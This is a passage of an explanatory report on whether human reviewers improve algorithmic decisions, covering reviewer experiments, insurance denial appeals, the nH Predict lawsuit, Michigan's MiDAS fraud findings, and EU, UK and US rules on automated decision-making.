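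Participants took 14.9 minutes for 40 cases when they estimated first and 11.4 minutes when they didn't, or about 8 seconds more for each of the 25 cases where they had to answer twice. The extra step would take far longer for an official who has to read a whole file before estimating, unless she was going to read it anyway. She may also put less effort into an estimate she expects to revise. Portela and colleagues suggest this is one reason some participants who knew they would see the algorithm's prediction made worse initial predictions than those who knew they wouldn't, although the second group had only 17 people.

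### Requiring reasons

Some courts treat a tool's prediction as the default and require judges to justify any override. Green and Chen tested the default alone by pre-filling the answer form with the score's prediction and letting participants change it without giving a reason. This made no significant difference compared with simply showing the score. The study doesn't show whether requiring a reason would have an effect.

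Written reasons could show whether an officer overrode a recommendation because she knew an extra fact or because she disagreed with the threshold. But if only overrides require a reason, agreeing becomes easier. Suppose an officer overrides 10 recommendations a day and takes five minutes to write each reason. She would spend 50 minutes a day on writing that she could avoid by agreeing. She may override less often just to finish work earlier, and her managers may mistake this for growing trust in the model.

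Requiring reasons for every decision would remove that incentive but take more than four hours a day. A faster option would be to require them for a random sample of cases, chosen before anyone knows whether the officer will agree.

### Telling staff what happened

Feedback on outcomes made people less accurate in Green and Chen's second experiment. Participants who assessed defendants with the score and learned each outcome did no better than people who had never seen the score. After the first case, people given feedback began to give more extreme answers. Estimates of 0% became 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for loans.

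They had apparently made yes-or-no predictions because the outcomes were yes-or-no. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, an estimate of 0% earns the full reward of 1 seven times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.70. An estimate of 30% earns 0.79 on average, even though it never matches the outcome exactly.

Summaries of many outcomes might work better than single outcomes. An agency could tell an officer that, of the last 100 people she rated as a 30% risk, 45 missed court. None of these experiments tested that kind of feedback. There is also some evidence that seeing outcomes helps people judge their own accuracy. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of their own accuracy matched their real accuracy only in the part where they learned what had happened.

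Following up cases costs an agency money, and the results may take months to arrive. In a court, the results would also cover only the defendants whom judges released. A judge would see which releases went badly but not which detentions were unnecessary, so this feedback could lead her to reject more recommendations to release, even if she was already rejecting too many.

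## What can an appeal by the affected person correct?

Officials seldom find out which of their refusals were mistaken, but the people they refuse often know. An appeal lets those people tell someone who can change the decision. US health insurance provides good evidence of how well this works, because many insurers must report how many refusals people contest and how many of those they reverse.

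Most of the figures concern prior authorisation, which requires doctors to get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. It affects nearly everyone in Medicare Advantage. These private plans covered 33 million people in 2024 under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans.

### What the patient can add

Suppose an insurer uses software to estimate how long patients will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The software estimates 17 days for Walter, a hypothetical 84-year-old with a broken hip, and the insurer stops paying on day 18.

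Walter might appeal because his record is wrong. It might list him as living with his wife, who could help him at home, when she died last year. Or the record might be correct but incomplete, because the facility never sent the therapist's note that he can't yet climb the stairs to his bedroom. His circumstances might also have changed since the estimate, for example if he caught a chest infection on day 15 and had to stop therapy.

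He could win on any of these grounds, but a reversal wouldn't necessarily mean the prediction was bad. An estimate of 17 days may have been reasonable for a man with a wife at home. If the note was missing, the facility may be at fault. If he fell ill on day 15, the estimate may have been right when the software produced it.

Walter's doctor could also argue that the insurer applied the wrong rule. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have not been allowed to use prior authorisation to make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself.

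Walter would find it much harder to show that the software underestimates stays for everyone who lives alone. He would have to compare other patients' estimates with how long they actually needed to stay, and only the insurer has that data. The reviewer can decide his appeal without looking at it.

### Refusals that a clinician signs

Software can affect which requests are refused without refusing any itself. In a common arrangement, it approves the requests that clearly meet the rules and passes the rest to a clinician. Suppose it approves 700 out of 1,000 requests, and clinicians refuse 100 of the other 300. A clinician signed every refusal, but only the 300 patients whose requests the software did not approve could have been refused.

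If the company tightens the threshold so that the software approves only 500 requests, and clinicians still refuse a third of what they see, refusals rise from 100 to about 167, even though the patients' need for treatment hasn't changed. If clinicians instead judge each file on its merits, refusals should rise much less, because the extra 200 requests had seemed clearly acceptable. An auditor could use this difference to check whether clinicians were reading the files, but a patient can't, because she sees only one letter with a doctor's name on it.

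Appeals also correct mistakes in only one direction. The software may approve treatment that nobody needs, but no patient appeals against an approval.

Some states specify what the clinician must do. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves such denials for licensed clinicians and also bars insurers' AI tools from basing a determination solely on group data. California's rule on group data is closer to Walter's complaint, because data on other patients' stays contain no information about his stairs.

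Neither law sets a minimum time for the review, so it may be hard to prove that a director who spent a minute on a file broke the rules. Federal law also largely displaces state insurance rules in Medicare Advantage, so these laws do little for the patients in the figures below.

### What a reversal rate means

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. Because this reversal rate covers only refusals that were appealed, it doesn't show that about 80% of all refusals are wrong.

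Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100, and the insurer reverses 80. The appeals have corrected 8% of all denials. Even if the insurer decided every appeal correctly, that establishes only that 80 denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has checked the other 900. If those were all right, 8% of the denials were wrong, and if they were all wrong, 98% were. More generally, if patients appeal a share $a$ of denials and win a share $r$ of their appeals, the share wrongly denied lies between

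$$ar \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - a(1-r)$$

Patients win nearly every appeal when insurers refuse nursing-facility care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers. In June 2024, these insurers refused 12% of requests for admission. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals.

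| | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals won | Share of all denials corrected | Possible share wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 80% | 8% | 8% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 9% to 98% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 17% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% | 2% to 95% |

The last two columns follow from the first two, assuming insurers decided every appeal correctly. This assumption is generous to both sides. As KFF notes, a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the right documents.

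Denials that nobody appealed may be more or less sound than those that were appealed. People have more reason to appeal when they can see an obvious mistake, which would make the unchallenged denials mostly sound. But a frail patient with no relatives nearby may give up even when the case is strong. Appeal rates also differ between insurers. Patients appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS Health.

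An auditor can narrow the range by checking a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. This is much easier than auditing bail decisions, because another doctor can read the patient's file, while a court can't learn how a detained defendant would have behaved. For an earlier report, published in 2022, the inspector general's office checked a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% of such denials met Medicare's coverage rules.

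That is roughly twice the share appeals were correcting at the time. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and won just over 80% of those appeals, which reversed about 6% of all denials. The sample is old and covered all kinds of treatment, so the share may be quite different for nursing care today. But it suggests that the true error rate can be well above the share of denials that appeals correct and still far below the share of appeals that succeed.

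The HHS inspector general's 2026 review also found patterns that no single appeal would have revealed. Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of all requests and refused 14% of them, while insurers that processed requests themselves refused 11%. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them. The inspector general questioned whether contractors were getting enough training and oversight.

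Reversal rates are not always high, even for care after a hospital stay. The American Hospital Association reported that in a companion review, when patients appealed, insurers had reversed 43% of refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, is fighting a lawsuit over a tool called nH Predict. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that the tool estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By this account, his insurance covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a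 year of care until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care, and that it knew the tool had a "90% error rate". This figure is a reversal rate. The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If those figures are right, their results are almost no evidence about the patients who didn't appeal. The inspector general's figure of 97% is much firmer, but it doesn't establish the tool's error rate either, because it concerns admission to a facility rather than length of stay, and the summary of the review doesn't mention nH Predict.

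In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all of the allegations but admits that people appealed on Lokken's behalf and that his plan did not cover his care after the denial. The appeals therefore did not get his care covered, and they could not have shown how the company used the tool with other patients.

The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. In 2025, Judge John Tunheim found that federal law barred several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but he let two continue, including one for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents told members that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that the company broke that promise if it used software instead.

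A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose records that no patient would see in an appeal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records from 2017 onwards about how it evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations. It does not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data.

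The magistrate judge did not resolve whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage. She cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that they may have contributed to the increase, but other changes at the company could have contributed too.

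The case is still far from trial. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek a class action on behalf of other patients, and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. These dates may move, because the magistrate judge asked both sides in September to propose extensions, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

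Patients of another insurer, Cigna, have asked a court in California to approve a class of 3 million. They accuse Cigna of unlawfully using an automated tool to deny claims, and they consider a class action the only realistic way to handle the case (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### Appeals under Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorisation for only a few services. In *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, announced a six-year test of a wider system called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The test began in six states in January 2026 and covers services such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS hired six technology companies to review the requests and invited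 them to use AI.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. This is a sensible way to supply a missing note, but it can be slow. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* describes a veteran with back pain so severe that he couldn't walk. After a WISeR company refused his injection, he waited another four weeks for approval.

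A formal appeal is harder to start. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that after an unfavourable prior authorisation decision, an appeal is available only if the provider performs the service anyway and submits a claim. A patient who goes without the treatment therefore cannot appeal, and a doctor who provides it anyway risks not being paid.

These rules matter more because CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from requests they refuse. To discourage wrongful refusals, it withholds or takes back the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. But before WISeR, people rarely appealed prior authorisation refusals in traditional Medicare, and most appeals failed. At the 2022 rates in the table, a company would lose its payment on appeal for only about 2 in every 100 refusals. Resubmissions may cost it more, and CMS also audits decisions and cuts payments for inaccuracy, so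 CMS probably has to rely mostly on those checks to discourage wrongful refusals.

Patients also need to know that a company has refused them. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to its contractors in early 2026. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three days. CMS told Zyter, in Arizona, that the company had sent no prior authorisation decision letters. Zyter replied that the problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

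A research letter in *JAMA* compared the six states in WISeR, a prior authorization pilot program, with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the program's first six months, use of the injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and use of the other services by 19.5%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the treatment that patients no longer received was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, and an appeals system can't correct that because there is no denial to appeal.

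In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding for the programme, but Hanson reports that the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted along party lines against ending the programme, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

A decision may already have done harm by the time anyone reviews it, as happened in Michigan. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency found tens of thousands of people guilty of benefit fraud through a computer system called MiDAS, in many cases with no human decision.

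MiDAS compared people's claims with their employers' wage reports. When the two didn't match, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and it could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Some mismatches arose because the system spread quarterly wages evenly across the weeks. Suppose a woman earns \$5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other nine weeks. Her employer reports only the quarterly total, which the system converts to \$400 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed.

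Her payslips would settle the matter in an appeal, if she learned of the finding in time. If she didn't, the agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, so \$3,000 in benefits could become a debt of \$15,000 before interest. The agency collected such debts from wages and tax refunds. Even if she won, the system would keep spreading other people's wages in the same way.

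The scale of the problem emerged only when the agency reviewed its findings in bulk, under pressure from a federal lawsuit that it settled in 2017. Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made by itself, 85% were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap in error rates doesn't measure how much staff helped, but their involvement didn't make the findings reliable.

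Repaying claimants did not undo all the harm. The agency withdrew its finding against a claimant named Grant Bauserman in 2015, but it had already seized his tax refunds. He and others sued over the harm done in the meantime. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a \$20 million settlement. By then, seven years had passed since the automatic findings stopped, and some of the people wrongly accused through MiDAS had filed for bankruptcy.

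## What do laws and providers' rules require of the human reviewer?

Most of Michigan's false fraud findings involved no human decision. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since 2018 barred organisations from making decisions about a person by automated processing alone if those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect. *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

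The ban covers only decisions that are solely automated, so adding a reviewer changes an organisation's legal position. If an officer really decides Dana's claim, the agency doesn't need an exception. The agency therefore has a reason to employ a reviewer even if she never improves a decision, and courts and regulators have had to work out when a reviewer's involvement makes a decision no longer solely automated.

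### When a score is already a decision

A lender could try to avoid the ban by buying a score from another company and having an employee act on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It told her the score and outlined the method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The German court that referred the case noted that lenders refused almost everyone with a low enough score.

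The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise nobody would have to explain a refusal properly, because the lender wouldn't know how the score worked and the credit agency, which would know, would have no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made.

The judgment doesn't define "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants seems to rely strongly on the score, but careful staff who check payslips and usually agree with an accurate score could produce the same figure. Comparing what staff decide with and without the score would distinguish the two cases, as it did in Dane County, but the Court didn't require this comparison.

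### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would make solely automated decisions easier to justify. The main change concerned when a company can call automation necessary for a contract. A bank can hardly argue that automation is necessary if its staff could assess loan applications themselves, but under the proposal it could. In an interview with Vorniceanu (2026), *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group EDRi objected that a company could then justify automation simply by designing its business around it.

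The first draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed the change to Article 22, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the removal in March. But the next draft kept part of the idea. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, keeps the ban and its limited exceptions, while a recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation) states that a decision needn't be one that only a machine could take. A bank could cite that recital in court, though it would carry less weight than a change to the article.

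The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, after which the two can start negotiating. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft. Article 22 stays as it is until Parliament and the Council agree.

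### Uber's suspended drivers

The best-known disputes over Article 22 concern Uber drivers who lost access to the app. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that Uber's employees had decided to dismiss several drivers accused of fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.

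A much larger case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked with the Dutch one, explains that Uber's systems, without human intervention, temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. A low rating may reflect only a passenger's annoyance about the route. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the Dutch authority also found that Uber had failed to inform drivers adequately about these systems.

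Uber disputes much of this and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that staff reviewed those cases before any permanent removal, and that it had never automated permanent removals (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber \$966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

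Even if Uber is right about permanent removals, its defence doesn't cover temporary suspensions. Suppose the system suspends a driver on Friday evening and an employee clears him on Monday. The employee has corrected the mistake, but the driver has lost a weekend's income because of a decision no person made. The regulator treated such suspensions as significant decisions in their own right, so a later review didn't make them lawful.

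### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The new rules on automated decisions, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, took effect on 5 February 2026. They generally allow organisations to make significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement, but organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Organisations can use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest.

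A British lender no longer needs a human reviewer before it refuses a loan, but it must provide one afterwards if the applicant asks. This protects only applicants who ask, and most of the American patients whose insurers refused to cover treatment never appealed.

The definition of "meaningful" still matters because it determines whether the safeguards apply. The ICO sets out five tests in its draft guidance, which was still not final in November:

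- **Timing:** the reviewer assesses the decision before it takes effect, while she can still change it.
- **Influence:** her assessment can affect the outcome.
- **Authority:** she has the discretion and the power to alter the decision.
- **Training:** she understands the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- **Relevant facts:** she takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

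The tests apply to each decision separately. If an agency sends out 1,000 automated refusals and an officer checks 50 of them first, the other 950 are still solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the decision to issue a warning passes the tests because a manager reviews the records before making it. A bank whose system raises credit limits automatically doesn't meet the tests, even if staff look at any case that a customer challenges.

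The DWP's screening of benefit advances is hard to judge by these tests. The employee who approves or declines a request has full authority and can't defer to a score she never sees. But she can hardly understand a model's limitations when she doesn't know it referred the case. The arrangement probably meets the tests because she makes the decision herself, although the training test works better when the reviewer can see the score.

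Ministers can declare by regulation that a described kind of case does or doesn't involve a person meaningfully. The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rules on entirely automated decisions if a person merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome, so providing an override button could be enough even if nobody presses it.

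### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

Organisations can fail these tests without realising it. On the day it published the draft, the ICO also reported on more than 30 employers who had voluntarily discussed their recruitment tools with it. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, many of these employers described their tools as supporting human decisions, but often no human was meaningfully involved.

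Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 applications and picks five people to interview. She can truthfully say that she chose the five, but she didn't really reject the other 950, because she never looked at their applications.

The same misunderstanding may distort official figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses that handled digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It suggests that true use is low because many systems keep a person involved, but the recruiters believed the same about their own systems. In a separate survey, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Those figures reflect what organisations think they do, and the sample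 of more than 30 volunteers is too small to estimate how often organisations are wrong.

### The power to override under the AI Act

Organisations can't escape Article 14 of the EU's AI Act by adding a reviewer, because it requires human oversight of high-risk systems even where a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider (usually the developer) to supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

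- understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

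These are mostly duties to make oversight possible. The provider of a fraud model must give officers a way to reverse a flag, but the provider isn't in breach if a reviewer never reverses one. A separate article requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act divides responsibility wrongly between provider and deployer. The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where caseloads and managers influence how people use a score. For example, a software company might display a warning that scores can be wrong, and the agency using the software might then give each officer 60 files a day. The company could reasonably say it had done its part, but the officer would have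 no more time to review each file.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. A regulator can't prove that an officer deferred too much without knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody knows it. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people use AI, and to hold both providers and deployers to account. The Act mentions no cognitive bias other than automation bias, so it doesn't warn about algorithm aversion, which can do as much damage.

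An amendment that the Council approved on 29 June postponed the EU's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here, as datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* reports, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to national authorities that weren't ready.

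### US states and AI developers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and state rules differ in what they require of a reviewer. California's privacy regulator finalised one of the most detailed tests in September 2025. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that uses an automated system without such a reviewer for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must notify people beforehand and generally let them opt out or appeal to a human. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

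Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, instead provided for human review after the decision, through an appeal against adverse decisions, where technically feasible. The state postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. Some states have also reserved insurance denials for clinicians, as in the Arizona and California laws described earlier.

AI developers also set their own conditions, which apply wherever their customers are. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, credit, housing, insurance and essential government services. Google's policy of December 2024 similarly bans automated decisions that materially harm people's rights if they are made without "human supervision", which could mean less than reviewing each case. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 sets stricter requirements for the reviewer.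 In fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance, a qualified professional in the field must review the output before it becomes final. This rule covers only consumer-facing uses, so it may not apply to a tool that one business supplies to another.

None of these policies sets a minimum time or a standard of accuracy for the review. A developer would also struggle to enforce them. It may be able to see that a bank is asking its model to assess thousands of loan applications, but not whether anyone at the bank reads the answers. The applicant isn't a party to the contract between the developer and the bank, and may not know which model the bank used.

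### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, whose experiments with Chen were described earlier, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some prohibited solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. All of them relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the research suggested that people mostly can't do so reliably.

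Green argues that human oversight doesn't work, and also that it can make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt without making it much safer. Suppose a council would refuse to buy a fraud model that wrongly flags 150 of every 1,000 claims if the flags led automatically to refusals, but agrees to buy it once the vendor explains that an officer will review every flag. If the officer catches 10 of the mistakes, 140 honest claimants are still refused under a system that the council wouldn't have accepted without her.

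It also changes who is blamed. When a newspaper finds one of the 140, the vendor can say that the model only made a recommendation, and the council can say that an officer approved the refusal, even though she had neither the data to see that the model was unreliable nor the power to replace it.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, at sentencing. The court relied partly on judges' discretion and on written warnings about the tool's limits. The court could have asked for evidence on whether judges who read such warnings use the scores better.

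The evidence on the first step of Green's argument is mixed. Allegheny's call workers often made up for scores that were too low, and Dane County's judge spared people unnecessary bail that the tool recommended. But Green's objection stands even if some reviewers succeed, because lawmakers assume success without checking. None of the ICO's five tests covers whether the reviewer's changes are usually right. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the authority, discretion and case reports that such tests check for, and most of them still did worse than the tool.

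### Reasons to keep a person anyway

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several roles for people besides catching errors, including taking responsibility, justifying a decision and protecting the dignity of the person affected. The scholars want lawmakers to specify which role the reviewer is meant to play, because each calls for different powers and training.

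Accountability is the most common of these reasons. A court can ask an official why she refused Dana, and an official who has to answer may take more care. But Green's point about blame limits this argument. It is fair to hold the official responsible for ignoring a letter in the file, but not for a fault in the model that she could not have seen. So a rule that names a responsible official also needs to name someone responsible for choosing the model.

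The argument from dignity doesn't depend on accuracy. Reuben Binns argued in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, which a system that generalises from other cases can't do. On this view, Dana is owed a human reader for her letter even if officers make as many mistakes as the model. Many people seem to feel something similar. The ICO cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. But this argument doesn't justify using a reviewer who doesn't read the file. Telling Dana that a person considered her case when someone only clicked "confirm" is arguably more disrespectful than admitting that a machine refused her.

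People who are bad at correcting single cases can also be useful for stopping a system. The overrides of the reviewer in the break-even table reduce the number of correct decisions by 70 in every 1,000 when the model is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose the model handles 1,000 claims a day, and a software fault raises its errors from 50 a day to 400. If she notices the odd results and halts the system after two days, rather than leaving the fault for an audit to find after twenty, she prevents 6,300 extra mistakes, provided staff can handle the claims by hand about as well as the model normally does. Her bad overrides would take 90 days to cancel that out.

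To do this, the officer has to see enough cases to notice a pattern and be able to stop the system without risking her job. Article 14 requires a stop button, but she may hesitate to use it if every hour of delay adds to a backlog that her manager will ask about.

### Proving that oversight works first

Green proposes instead that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this case, and the agency could proceed only with their approval.

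An agency could run a basic test cheaply by giving its officers old claims with known outcomes and counting how many of the model's errors they catch and how many correct predictions they spoil. Under the break-even rule, the more accurate the model is, the better the officers have to be to pass. Old cases wouldn't represent every claimant because of selective labels, so a randomised trial like Colorado's would be better evidence where the agency can afford one.

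Even a good result may not last. Officers who know they are taking part in a test may read more carefully than they will a year later with a full caseload, so the agency would have to repeat the test. While the agency waits for proof, staff go on deciding without the model. If they make more mistakes that way, a strict burden of proof keeps a worse system in place simply because it was there first. Green's proposal would be fairer if the agency also had to measure its existing decisions in the same way.

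Small agencies may have too few cases to run their own trial and would want to rely on results from elsewhere. That is risky because a tool designed for many places seems to have worked poorly in Dane County.
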